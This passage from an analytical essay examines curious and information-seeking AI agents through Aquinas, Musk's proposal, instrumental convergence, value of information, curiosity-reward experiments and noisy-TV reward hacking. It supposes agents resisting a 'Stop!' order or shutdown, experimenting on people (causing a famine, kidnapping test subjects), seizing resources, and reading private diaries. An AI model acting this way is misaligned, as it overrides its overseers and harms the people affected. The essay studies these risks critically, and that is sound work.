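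Patel also objected that people can excel at finding the truth and still serve terrible ends, as some German physicists did under the Nazis. Musk replied that scientists trapped in such a system do physics within it. That may excuse some of the scientists, but it also implies that a love of truth about physics doesn't determine how someone will use that knowledge.

Similarly, an agent can seek the truth without telling it. Patel asked why an AI couldn't lie to people while remaining correct about the laws of physics, and Musk replied that nobody can fool physics. The formula for information gain measures only changes in the agent's own beliefs. A psychologist may learn more from an experiment if the volunteers don't know its real purpose, and an agent that wanted only information would have no reason to be more honest than the experiment required.

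### Which objections depend on the definition

Alexander sums up the objection to Musk by pointing out that researchers study fruit flies out of curiosity, and the flies seldom benefit. The essay then lists ways a curious AI might go wrong. They don't all apply to the same agent, and the mathematics helps show which apply to which.

One worry is that a curious AI might eventually replace people with random noise, because noise is more complex. An entropy-seeking agent might well do this, but an information-seeking agent would not, since it learns nothing from noise.

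Alexander also imagines an AI that wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system and destroys the solar system because it can be completely certain about empty space. The newsletter writer thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, makes a similar point about Musk's later version: if an AI wants to know where humanity will go, the easiest answer to obtain is "nowhere". These are good objections to an agent that wants to be certain about what it will see next, like Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeker, which blinds itself to avoid surprises. They are weaker against an agent that wants information gain, because its beliefs also cover how people would respond to actions it hasn't taken, and killing everyone would leave most of those questions unanswered forever.

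So Musk could avoid several objections by defining curiosity as information gain, but he would still have to get an AI to have this goal and not one that merely resembles it. Alexander explains that reinforcement learning rewards behaviour, and that many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training. An AI might uncover lost Mayan cities, send probes to Neptune's moons and pass every test of curiosity, while its actual goal was the one that ends with an empty solar system. Alexander admits that this problem is no worse for xAI than for anyone else who trains an AI to have a particular goal.

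Other objections apply fully to the information-seeking agent, including that it would lose interest in people. Alexander mentions scientists who made colonies of very happy rats to see what would happen, and who went back to less pleasant experiments once they knew. A defender of Musk could answer that people, unlike rats, keep inventing things, so there will always be something new to learn about them.

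The formula may not support this answer. If human history is partly a matter of chance and the agent has already learned the probabilities, then it can't predict what people will do next, but it learns nothing by watching them, just as it learns nothing from the next flash of the coin lever. If history isn't a matter of chance, it unfolds from facts that the agent could in principle discover sooner by other means, perhaps by scanning everyone's brain. An entropy-seeking agent would keep watching people as long as they were unpredictable, but it might find a noisy tile just as good. The change that stops an agent from staring at noise also removes its reason to value people merely for being hard to predict.

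A second objection is that the agent might find people interesting and experiment on them. Suppose it has two theories of human nature and considers them equally likely. They agree about how people behave in a well-fed city, but one implies that people share food in a famine and the other that they hoard it. The agent would learn nothing about which theory is right by watching the city for a century, but it would gain 1 bit of information by causing a famine. It wouldn't need the famine if historical records already settled the question, and it would presumably use records wherever it could. But some questions have no records, and the formula has no term for the suffering that experiments to answer them would cause.

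The theorem about untaken actions makes this worse, because it implies that the agent comes to know what people would do if it frightened them, separated them from their children or let them fall ill. The agent may infer some of this from what it has already seen, but where it can't, it has a reason to do these things to find out.

Musk compares humanity with rocks and with a handful of extra robots, and humanity is easily more interesting than either. Patel asked whether people are as interesting as whatever an AI could turn them into. Musk replied that many copies of the same robot would be dull, but thezvi points out that an AI that cared about variety could make its robots different from one another. An agent that maximises information compares keeping people as they are with every other use it could make of them and of the space and energy they need. Musk's argument shows that people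 are worth something to such an agent, but for them to be safe, leaving them alone would have to be worth more to it than any of the alternatives.

### The best reply on Musk's behalf

The best case for the proposal probably comes from the result about traps. Extinction is irreversible, so an agent that still had something to learn from people would have a reason not to destroy them yet. An AI that cared only about making as many paper clips as possible would lack even this reason. Musk doesn't claim certainty, and he could say that a weak reason to keep people alive is better than none. His case is stronger if people differ in ways that nobody could infer from a sample, because each person would then be a separate source of information, and the agent would lose something with every death.

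This reply is sound, but it protects people only while they have information the agent hasn't yet recorded. Suppose a linguist cares about the last speaker of a language only as a source. She will want him alive until she has recorded the language. If she could copy everything he knows in an afternoon, she would have no reason to want him alive after that. Alexander predicts that a superintelligence would do roughly this to everyone, by scanning all humans and studying simulations of them. Nobody knows whether such scans are possible, but a safety plan shouldn't depend on their being impossible.

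The reserve is also a poor model of the protection people would want, because chimpanzees in a reserve don't decide where its boundaries are. People have also kept chimpanzees in laboratories, often out of scientific curiosity. When they have stopped such experiments, it has usually been because they came to care about the chimpanzees rather than because they lost interest in the results.

Alexander calls understanding the universe a very admirable goal for an AI, but says it can't be the whole plan. He would first build AI that follows orders, because its owner could then order it to be curious and say "Stop!" if it began to vivisect people. The information-seeking agent has no reason to obey such an order unless it learns something by obeying. As with being switched off, it has a reason to resist whenever it would lose more information by stopping than it would gain.

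### The agent and the missing end

By Aquinas's standards, this agent has the fault of the missing end in its purest form. An entomologist who never thinks of God still wants other things, perhaps to be honest and to be home for dinner. None of these is the end Aquinas had in mind, but they limit what she does to learn about beetles. The agent has no other wants to limit it, so it fits more closely than any monk could Bernard's description of those who want to know only in order to know.

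Aquinas's complaint would differ slightly from Bernard's. He would object that the agent ranks no truth above another, but he wouldn't object merely because it values knowledge. The agent values a bit about a telephone number as much as a bit about the origin of the universe. A follower of Finnis could agree with that objection, since Finnis didn't think every truth equally worth knowing either.

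The other faults on Aquinas's list mostly don't apply to the agent that causes a famine. It has no harmful aim, because it isn't studying in order to starve anyone. It isn't prying, because it doesn't mean to disparage or disturb anyone. It may not be overreaching, if it is clever enough to interpret the results correctly. It neglects no duty, unless a machine can have duties. The famine is wrong because the method is cruel, and Aquinas's list doesn't cover cruel methods, though someone could say that the agent learns from a forbidden source.

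When judging human inquirers, readers who don't share Aquinas's theology can disregard the missing end and lose very little, because almost everyone has other desires and duties that serve much the same purpose as that end. But for an agent with a single goal, the missing end is the fault that best explains what is wrong. These readers can still condemn the agent without bringing God back, through the weaker demand that inquirers consider how their inquiry could affect other people and be willing to stop because of it. The agent fails this demand because its formula includes the effect of its inquiry on people only as something else to learn about.

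The agent in the *AIXIjs* grid had the same kind of goal and did no harm, because there was nobody else in the grid. A pure desire for information is as disordered in that agent as it would be in a superintelligence, but how dangerous it is depends on what the agent can do and who lives in the world it studies.

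## Knowledge as a means: why agents with other goals would seek it too

A machine can seek knowledge without valuing it for its own sake. A program that repairs other programs will usually do better if it reads the error log first, and a machine that searches for a cure will have to run experiments. For these agents, knowledge is a means to their goals. Decision theorists can calculate how much such an agent would give up for a piece of information. If the agent's goal doesn't count the harm done in getting that information, the same calculation shows how much harm it would do.

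### What a piece of information is worth

The *value of information* is how much better an agent expects to do at its goal if it learns something before acting:

value of information = Σ P(e) × max E[U(a) | e] − max E[U(a)] − cost

Each e is something the agent might learn, and P(e) is the probability that it will. U(a) measures how well the result of action a serves the agent's goal, and E is the expected value. The sum is the value the agent expects if it learns first and then picks the best action given what it has learned. The formula then subtracts both the value the agent expects if it picks the best action now and what it gives up to find out.

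Suppose a prize worth 100 is in one of two drawers, and the agent may open only one. It is 70 per cent confident that the prize is in the left drawer. If it chooses now, it opens the left drawer and has an expected gain of 70. If it first learns where the prize is, it gets 100. The information is therefore worth 30, and the agent would give up anything less than that to get it. Nothing else it could learn about the drawers is worth more.

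A hint that is correct 80 per cent of the time is worth 10, because an agent that follows it gets the prize 80 times in 100 instead of 70. A hint that is correct only 60 per cent of the time is worth nothing, because the agent will open the left-hand drawer whichever drawer the hint points to. Even when it points to the right-hand one, the prize is still more likely to be in the left, by 61 per cent to 39.

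| What the agent could learn | Expected information gain | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| Where the prize is | 0.88 bits | 30 |
| A hint that is right 80% of the time | 0.24 bits | 10 |
| A hint that is right 60% of the time | 0.02 bits | 0 |
| Whether the left drawer has a red or green lining (even odds) | 1 bit | 0 |

An agent that wanted only information would rather learn the colour of the lining than the location of the prize, while an agent that wants the prize has no reason to look at the lining.

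### Why free information never looks like a bad deal

In 1967 the British mathematician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers an ideal agent's expected result. Torsell points out in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024) that Hosiasson had already published a similar argument in 1931, and that Frank Ramsey had left one in an unpublished note.

The proof relies on the agent being able to ignore what it learns. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare the agent to a government that wants to maximise the nation's total income and may set a different tax regime in each American state. The government can't do worse than with the best single regime, because it could choose that regime everywhere. In the same way, an agent that picks the best action for each thing it might learn can't expect to do worse than one that picks a single action for all of them. Pettigrew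 (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, adds that the agent should expect to do strictly better if there is any chance it will learn something that makes another action better than its original choice.

The theorem concerns what the agent expects, not what will happen. Pettigrew's example is someone who thinks sun, wind and rain equally likely. Staying in is worth 8 to him. Going out is worth 14 if it is sunny, 6 if it is windy and 1 if it rains, which averages 7, so he plans to stay in. Then he learns that it isn't raining. Going out is now worth 10 on average, so he goes, finds that it is windy and gets 6. Learning something true has left him 2 worse off. But he was right to find out, because beforehand he could expect about 9.3 from finding out and only 8 from not finding out.

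Good assumed that the agent maximises its expected result and revises its beliefs by the rules of probability. The agent must also learn which one of several mutually exclusive answers is true, and looking must not affect anything its success depends on. A cook who opens the oven to see whether a soufflé has risen may break this last condition by making it fall.

Philosophers have found cases outside these conditions in which an agent should prefer not to know. Ahmed and Salow imagine a clock with one hand, 60 possible positions and no markings. A glance tells you the hand's position only to within one, so if it is at 53, you learn that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those numbers are even. If someone then offers you a bet on odd and a bet on even, each costing 60 cents and paying a dollar, the glance will always lead you to buy the losing one.

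In another case, from Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*, a superintelligent agent called Sia wants only paperclips. A perfect predictor has already given her 100 of them if it predicted that she would later hand one back. If she learns what it predicted, she will have no reason to hand one back, and the predictor will have known this and given her nothing. On the orthodox theory of planning ahead, Sia should give up 90 paperclips to stay ignorant, which leaves her with 9 after she hands one back.

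*Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem doesn't extend to agents whose beliefs are too vague for exact probabilities. For one very cautious kind of agent with such beliefs, *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) attributes the problem to having to act on what the agent learns. If the agent may ignore the information, its value is again never negative. The theorem is a good guide for ordinary tasks, since a machine repairing a program will seldom face a perfect predictor or an unmarked clock.

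### Costs that the agent doesn't count

Ahmed and Salow explain that "free" rules out anything the agent considers a cost, including time and missed opportunities as well as money. It doesn't rule out harm to other people that the agent doesn't consider, so gathering information that is free in Good's sense can still do a great deal of damage.

Suppose the woman who hid the prize recorded its location in her diary, and reading the diary would harm her by 50, on the same scale as the prize. If the agent's goal includes only the prize, the calculation is 100 − 70 − 0 = 30, and it reads the diary. Including her harm gives 30 − 50 = −20, so the two would do better overall if the agent guessed. The agent has no wish to hurt her, and would read the diary just as readily if she didn't mind.

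A designer could include the harm to her in the agent's goal but give it too little weight. At half weight the agent still gains 30 − 25 = 5, and it leaves the diary alone only if the harm counts for more than 60 per cent of its true size. Punishment might also deter the agent, but its effect depends on the chance of being caught. With a 40 per cent chance of a fine of 50, the expected fine is 20, which is less than the 30 the agent gains from reading. A larger fine would either stop the agent or give it a reason to read the diary when nobody was looking.

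An agent that counts the harm to her in full might still read the diary. If the prize were worth 1,000, finding it for certain would be worth 300, which is more than a harm of 50. Someone who thinks a diary's owner should decide whether to share its contents would say the agent still has no right to read it. The same problem arose with the health ministry that wanted a million private records.

### The convergence argument

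The agent in this example wants a prize, but agents with very different goals would also want to know where things are. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems of almost any design would tend to protect themselves, keep their current goals and acquire resources, unless someone explicitly counteracted these tendencies. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, developed this into the thesis of instrumental convergence, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain means because these would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He lists survival, keeping one's final goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources.

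Bostrom discusses information as part of cognitive enhancement. He argues that agents will tend to value "many kinds of information" as a means, because better-informed decisions are more likely to achieve their goals. He sees no general reason to expect an agent to seek useless knowledge, since it might not value knowledge for its own sake. He adds that the usual calculation of the value of information assumes that knowledge has no final value, so it underestimates that value for an agent that enjoys knowing things.

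Some agents may want less knowledge than they could have. An agent with a reliable expert to consult may not need to know much itself, and learning takes time, effort and storage. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a mathematical model of the argument about resources. They divide the universe into regions where an agent can use or collect resources, and at the end the agent adds up its scores for the states of all the regions. It is *indifferent* to a region if nothing that happens there changes its score. They prove that if the agent can collect more from such a region than it puts in, and the surplus would let it reach a better result elsewhere than it otherwise could, then every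 optimal plan takes resources from that region. This holds even if the agent cares slightly about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose there.

In their toy example, each region is a row of positions marked 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to gain a unit of energy, which leaves an X, and it can spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If those regions contain enough 0s to convert, it burns every position, or all but one, in the region it doesn't care about. If people lived there and wanted a particular arrangement of 0s and 1s, they would almost certainly lose it.

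Other writers had predicted that intelligent machines would cooperate with people, because trade is useful too. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that their agent would trade with people only as long as it gained more by trading than by force. By the same reasoning, an agent would ask the woman where the prize is only if asking were easier than reading her diary.

The model supports the claim about harm better than the claim about knowledge. Its agent already knows how the universe works, so it has nothing to find out, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares leave the search for information by more limited agents to future work. They do mention an earlier thought experiment by Soares that illustrates both claims. A powerful AI told to cure cancer tries to kidnap people as test subjects, because it needs to learn which treatments work and nothing in its goal counts against kidnapping.

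### Finding the incentive in a diagram

An engineer usually wants to know what one particular system would have a reason to find out. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) offers a test that needs only a diagram of causes and effects. The diagram has a node for the agent's decision, a node for what the agent is trying to maximise, and a node for every other relevant fact. Arrows run from causes to effects, and an arrow from a fact to the decision means that the agent knows that fact when it decides.

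Their example is a program that recommends how many calories someone should eat to be as fit as possible. The best number depends on the person's physical activity, which the program can't observe. It can read the step count on a fitness tracker, which depends on activity. There is also an estimate of walking distance, based only on the step count.

To test one of these facts, the engineer tries to trace a path to it from the fitness node. The path may go backwards from effects to causes and then forwards to other effects, but it can't pass through information the program already has. The path from fitness to activity is clear, so the program has a reason to find out about activity directly. The path to the distance estimate runs through the step count, which the program already has, so the estimate would add nothing.

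A further rule covers two causes with a common effect. Burglars and small earthquakes can both set off a house alarm. A homeowner deciding whether to hurry back because of burglars normally has no reason to check for earthquakes. Once she knows the alarm has gone off, she does have a reason, because news of an earthquake would make a burglary less likely.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) proves that, for a single decision, no test using the diagram alone can do better than checking for a path. If there is no path, the information is worthless to the agent whatever the probabilities are, and if there is one, the information is valuable for at least some probabilities. The paper's main example is a university that uses a program to predict applicants' grades. In the diagram, gender has no effect on grades, so the program has no incentive to use it. Race affects which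 school a student attends, and the school affects grades, so a program that sees the school may respond to race without being told the applicant's race. If the university withholds the name of the school, that incentive disappears.

Everitt and colleagues suggest using the test to find information that needs extra protection. In the example of the drawers, it would pick out the diary, because the prize's location is a cause of the diary entry. But the test leaves out any drawbacks of looking. The diary owner's distress doesn't affect the agent's score, so an engineer could apply the test correctly without thinking about her.

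### The work of curiosity without the love of discovery

In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a sufficiently intelligent machine wouldn't necessarily come to love knowledge just because it is so widely useful. They agree that a machine that never investigated anything would fail at most goals. But a machine can estimate what a piece of information is worth and go after it without any delight in discovery.

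Yudkowsky and Soares answer the objection that nobody can estimate the value of a surprise. Someone who digs up a discoloured patch of ground just because it looks odd may find buried treasure that no calculation would have predicted, but a machine could learn from such cases that odd things are sometimes worth a look. It could then always investigate strange squawks from the bathroom, and investigate discoloured ground when that takes little effort. It might even do this better than people, because what people find interesting isn't always what is useful. People enjoyed the story that Thor throws lightning when he is angry, while students often find the far more useful physics of lightning dull.

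They also argue that a machine without a love of discovery wouldn't choose to acquire one. People open car doors to drive somewhere. A pill that made opening car doors delightful wouldn't help them get there, and it might delay them if they kept opening and closing the door for pleasure.

This is a convincing reply to anyone who infers that a machine will love knowledge because it needs it. It doesn't show that no machine will love knowledge, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that it does. They think pure calculation is the most likely method for a superintelligence, but not a certain one. Curiosity rewards are given for exploring, and Yudkowsky and Soares allow that an AI which earned rewards for exploring early in its training might develop instincts of its own.

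Studiousness restrains the natural desire to know, but an agent that seeks information only when it calculates that this serves its goal has no such desire. It won't neglect its work to read about shipwrecks, but it will leave a person's diary alone only if its goal gives it a reason to.

### Objections to convergence

Gallow objects that Bostrom moves too quickly from what would be useful to an agent to what the agent will pursue. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their aims, but most people don't try to become billionaires, because it would take a lot of time and they would probably fail. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related point about agents with several goals. Even if power would help with one goal, it doesn't follow that an agent will sacrifice all the others to get it. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*,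 argues that Bostrom also needs an account of what it is to promote a goal. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, another recent criticism, concerns only whether rational agents must preserve their goals, so it doesn't challenge the claim that they would seek information.

Gallow then asks what Sia would do if her desires were chosen at random from all possible desires. In a one-off decision between any two options, she is as likely to prefer the first as the second. But she is somewhat more likely to choose options that leave less to chance, preserve her desires or give her more choices later. Gallow finds no similar bias towards cognitive enhancement, and remarks that enhancement might leave more to chance, since Sia can't know what she would choose once she was cleverer.

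Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the thesis. He also considers an agent with random goals, but compares the sets of results that different choices make possible. In the example of the drawers, an agent that must choose without looking can have a 70 per cent chance of the prize or a 30 per cent chance. An agent that looks first can still have either chance by ignoring what it sees, and it can also make sure of getting or avoiding the prize. Looking therefore helps an agent that wants to avoid the prize as much as one that wants to get it. In general, free information never shrinks the set of possible results, so an agent with random goals is at least as likely to take it as to refuse it. If the information enlarges the set, the agent is more likely to take it than not.

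Gallow and Tarsney reach different answers mainly because they describe the agent's options differently. Gallow lets Sia care about any difference between two courses of action, including whether she gathered information, and notes that she might prefer not to know what the future holds. Tarsney doesn't count gathering information as part of the final result, so his agent can't mind doing it, which he admits is an idealisation. It fits a machine trained only on whether it finished the task, although training might also give it preferences about how it works.

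Tarsney himself cautions that, in practice, an agent can almost never gain information without giving something up. An agent that spends an hour in an archive, for example, loses an hour of work. Each option makes possible some results that the other doesn't, so nobody can say which one the agent will choose without knowing its goal. He thinks convergence is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents that have a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power.

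The objections weaken the claim that unknown machines will amass knowledge whatever their goals are. They do much less to weaken the narrower claim that an agent will usually find something out if it bears on the agent's task and the agent sees little downside to doing so. The diary example depends only on this narrower claim. Having several goals protects the woman only if at least one of them includes consideration for her.

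### When an agent has enough knowledge

Aquinas holds that the end determines how much of a means is enough, and this rule fits some agents exactly. If an agent wants only to obtain a prize, knowing where the prize is has no value once the agent has it. Gallow imagines an AI, Sia, whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Enhancing her own mind first would only delay the milk.

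The rule is less reliable when a little more certainty can always improve the result. Bostrom describes an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it still can't be completely sure that it counted correctly or that every clip meets the specification, so it checks. Each further check adds less certainty than the one before, but if the agent has nothing better to do, it will keep checking and will acquire more resources to check with.

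Suppose that doing the job correctly is worth 100, that the agent thinks there is a 1 per cent chance it has made a mistake, and that each test would catch half of any remaining mistakes in time to fix them. The first test is then worth 0.5, the second 0.25, the third about 0.13 and the fourth about 0.06. If the agent loses 0.1 by running a test, it runs three and stops. If it loses nothing, it never stops, although all the tests together can't be worth more than 1. If each test also did 50 worth of harm to someone the agent didn't care about, it would still keep testing, and the total harm would grow without limit.

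An agent whose goal sounds limited may therefore keep looking for information, and one with an unlimited goal may stop. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants to eat as much delicious cheesecake as it can, forever. It might use up a galaxy in its first million years, trying every plausible recipe. When the improvements become tiny, it stops experimenting and turns the remaining galaxies into the best cheesecake it has found. It stops because experiments use up material it could eat, whereas the agent with 32 paperclips has no competing use for its resources.

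Too much medicine would harm the patient Aquinas's physician is trying to help, but a paperclip-making agent can run another test without harming the paperclips. The agent will stop only if it loses something it cares about by inquiring further, or if nothing more it could learn would improve its result. It will stop at the right time only if it also takes into account what everyone else loses.

An agent could also do wrong even if it takes only as much knowledge as its goal requires. Suppose it opens the woman's diary and reads only the line that gives the location of the prize. It has limited what it learns as carefully as the physician limits the dose. Aquinas would have to object to the source of the knowledge, since the agent had no right to open the diary.

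## Experiments: agents rewarded for curiosity and language models that search

The agents in these arguments reason perfectly towards goals that someone has written down. Engineers instead train a program with rewards, and it learns to do whatever was rewarded, which may not be what the engineers intended. To find out what a reward for curiosity does, researchers have to train a program with one and watch it. They have done this since about 1990, first in tiny simulated worlds, later in video games, and recently with language models, the programs behind chatbots.

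### Paying an agent to be surprised

Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, defined curiosity as the desire to improve one's predictions of how an environment will react. In his earlier design, the agent has a "world model" that predicts what the agent will observe next, and the agent earns a reward whenever the prediction is wrong. Schmidhuber described the agent as getting bored with a situation once the world model has learned to predict it.

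Deepak Pathak and colleagues revived the idea in 2017 for agents that see the world as pictures. Predicting every dot of a picture is hard and mostly pointless, so their agent predicts a summary of the next picture instead. To learn what belongs in the summary, a network looks at two successive pictures and works out which action the agent took between them. It tends to leave out things the agent can't affect, such as clouds drifting past in the background. The reward is the size of the mistake:

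reward = (predicted summary − actual summary)²

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tested this reward in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari video games. They gave the agents no reward for playing well and no signal that a game had ended. In 75 per cent of the Atari games, the agents still scored higher than an agent acting at random. In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent trained with more computing power discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses.

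The scores rose because satisfying the agents' curiosity happened to require good play. In *Breakout*, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and the pattern of remaining bricks becomes more complicated the longer the player survives. Losing restores the full wall, which the agent has seen many times and can easily predict, so it learns not to lose. When Burda and colleagues let curious agents control both sides of *Pong*, the rallies grew so long that the game software broke down.

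Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers deliberately use novelty to guide players, so an agent that seeks novelty will often do what the designer wanted. Seeking novelty led to high scores mainly in games designed this way. In a few games, such as *Ice Hockey*, the curious agent did worse than one acting at random.

Random network distillation, another method from 2018, measures novelty without having the agent predict the future. The designer sets up one network at random and never changes it, then trains a second network to copy its output for each picture the agent sees. The second network's error is small for familiar pictures and large for new ones, so it serves as the measure of novelty. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) compared this method with the paper's own newer one in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which most curiosity rewards lead to no points. Random network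 distillation took about 50 million steps to make any progress, while the newer method took 20 million.

### The noisy television

Suppose an agent explores a building with a long corridor and a television that shows random dots, and it earns a reward for surprise. Its prediction error in the corridor starts at 8 and halves with each visit, because the corridor stays the same. At the television its error is always 5, because nobody can predict random dots.

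| Visit | Error in the corridor | Error at the television | Progress in the corridor | Progress at the television |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 0 |

At first the corridor gives the larger reward, but by the second visit the television does. The television's reward stays at 5 because only learning would reduce it and there is nothing to learn, while the corridor's reward keeps shrinking. The agent therefore turns towards the television more and more often, and eventually it stays there.

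Burda and colleagues hadn't noticed this problem in their games, so they built a maze to produce it. The maze had nine rooms, and the agent earned 1 point for reaching the last one. No agent found the goal without a curiosity reward, but agents with one usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Agents learned far more slowly with the television, although some eventually reached the goal consistently if the experiment ran long enough.

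The summary that Pathak and colleagues designed leaves out what the agent can't affect. It also fails when the agent has a channel button, because the agent can then affect the television. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes this weakness and notes that the general problem appeared almost as soon as researchers began to reward prediction errors.

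In a newer experiment, the agent failed completely. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, made a world of 900 squares, each showing a pattern of 200 black or white dots. Each square in the left half keeps the same pattern, while each square in the right half shows a new random pattern at every visit. The agent starts on the border and can walk into either half. After 35,000 steps, the researchers measured how well its world model predicted the patterns on the left, where learning was possible.

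An agent rewarded for surprise stopped visiting the left half within the first few thousand steps. Its final error there was 7.11, slightly worse than the 7.07 it would have had by guessing halfway between black and white for every dot. So it had learned nothing useful about the left half, although it could have learned that half completely.

### Paying for progress

Schmidhuber had already proposed a remedy in 1991, which was to reward the improvement in the agent's predictions and not the size of its mistakes:

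reward = error before learning − error after learning

In the last two columns of the table above, the television gives the agent no reward from the start, and the corridor gives a reward only while the agent is still getting better at predicting it. Schmidhuber wanted the agent to avoid wasting time on what it already knows or can't expect to learn. He tested the idea in a world with 100 states, some of which reacted predictably and some at random. The progress-seeking agent's prediction error fell up to ten times faster than that of an agent exploring at random.

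Progress is difficult to measure. If the agent learns from a random pattern and then predicts the same pattern again, it will seem to have improved slightly, even though it will do no better on the next one. Bhaskara and Wang found that rewarding improvement measured this way did worse than random walking in their grid. Their method trains a second network, the critic, to estimate how much error will remain on each square once the world model has learned all it can. The agent earns a reward only for error above that level.

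| What the agent earned a reward for | Final error on the learnable half |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random moves) | 2.35 |
| Surprise | 7.11 |
| Visiting squares it had seldom visited | 5.59 |
| Progress in a single learning step | 2.94 |
| Error above the critic's estimate | 1.86 |
| Error above the true minimum, supplied by the researchers | 1.74 |

The scores are averages over five runs. The critic works because it is easier to learn that a square is unpredictable than to learn what an ordinary square will show. The critic's estimate for the random squares was good after about 400 steps, long before the world model had finished learning. Random network distillation did well (2.22) when it measured the novelty of the agent's location, but failed (6.84) when it measured the novelty of the dots, since a random pattern is always new. The grid is very simple, and Bhaskara and Wang haven't yet tried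 the critic in a complicated world.

Hou and colleagues tried a similar reward in larger worlds. Their agent compares its world model's current error with a learned estimate of an earlier version's error. In one test, the agent drove a simulated car in a valley, and they counted how many combinations of position and speed it tried. They then added a control that the agent could use to freeze the car and display random readings. Pathak's method covered 91 per cent of the combinations without this control but only 13 per cent with it. Hou's agent covered 77 per cent without it, less than several other methods, and 67 per cent with it.

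*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes watching the television as a case of reward hacking, in which an agent collects a reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Looking at random dots has no value of information, because it can't improve any later decision. The designer rewarded surprise as a sign of learning, but the agent found surprise in the dots without learning anything.

Rewards for changes in belief can fail in another way. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, work out mathematically what the best possible agent would do under several such rewards. Suppose there are four hidden switches, each as likely to be on as off, which makes sixteen equally likely combinations. The agent can look at all four at once, or look at three of them one after another and never see the fourth. One plausible reward adds up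 how much the agent's probabilities change with each look. Seeing all four switches at once changes them by 1.875 in total, but seeing a single switch changes them by 1, so seeing three in turn gives a reward of 3. An agent with this reward would choose to know less because the changes add up to more when it learns in separate steps. A reward for information gain avoids this problem, since it is 4 bits for four switches and 3 bits for three.

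Viteri and colleagues also describe a machine with an alarm. At the start, the agent can either find out whether the alarm will ever ring, which makes the machine's display go dark, or keep the display, which shows random digits and colours whose odds the agent already knows. Agents rewarded for surprise keep the display. The same proofs cover agents rewarded for rarely seen observations, which make the same choice if they plan far enough ahead.

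### The faults in these agents

In Burda's maze, the television distracted the agent from its task. This resembles Aquinas's fault of neglected duty. The agent has no duties in the ordinary sense, but its designers gave it a job, and it spent its time on something useless. It was rewarded for both the job and the distraction, and only the size of the rewards ranked one above the other.

The only task of the agent in Bhaskara and Wang's grid is to learn, so it isn't neglecting anything else. Its fault is closer to overreach, because it keeps studying what it can't learn. Aquinas judges overreach by the inquirer's own ability, and the critic's estimate likewise depends on what the particular agent can learn. Bhaskara and Wang point out that a small network may be unable to learn a pattern that a larger one could, and that their reward steers the small network away from it.

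The match with overreach is imperfect, because overreach leads people into error, while this agent mostly stays ignorant. Also, a rule that always steered a student away from what she couldn't yet learn might keep her from hard subjects she would have mastered later. The critic can revise its estimate as the world model improves, but only if the agent sometimes returns to what it had avoided.

In Burda's maze, the agents without a curiosity reward showed the opposite failing. They never reached the last room, so they never learned that there was anything to reach. Aquinas would fault a student with such results for neglecting study. He thinks people neglect study because learning takes trouble, but these agents weren't avoiding trouble. Nothing they did earned any reward, so training did not favor any action over another.

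### Curiosity rewards for language models

After a language model learns to predict text, developers train it further with rewards. In mathematics, they usually have the model write several solutions to each problem while a program checks the final answers. Training makes the solutions with correct answers more likely. This works well, but the model tends to settle early on one way of reasoning. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) argues that models need a deliberate incentive to explore, but says it is unclear which of the older methods, if any, will work at the scale of a modern language model.

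Counting how often the model has tried something is one of the older methods. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, tried it by converting each solution into a short code and counting how often each code came up. Most solutions received the same code or a neighbouring one, so the method could hardly tell a new idea from an old one. They turned instead to the model's surprise at its own writing. If the model gave low probabilities to the words it ended up choosing, it earns a bonus:

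total reward = r + w × min( |r| / κ, α × surprise )

Here r is the ordinary reward for the answer and w is the bonus's weight, which falls during training. The number α puts surprise on a suitable scale, and κ limits the bonus to a fraction of r. This limit prevents the bonus from turning the penalty for a wrong answer into a reward. Otherwise, a model could earn a good reward by writing strange nonsense.

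Dai and colleagues trained a small model with 4 billion parameters and tested it on four sets of mathematics problems. The bonus raised its average score from 48.2 to 50.6 per cent. On one hard set, the share of problems it solved at least once in sixteen attempts rose from 41.9 to 48.5 per cent. Under the ordinary reward, the model gradually became as confident in its wrong answers as in its correct ones. The bonus penalised confident wrong answers more than hesitant ones, and the model remained more confident in its correct answers.

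When Dai and colleagues kept the bonus's weight constant throughout training, the average score was 48.2, the same as with no bonus. The best schedule kept the weight high early in training and then removed the bonus abruptly.

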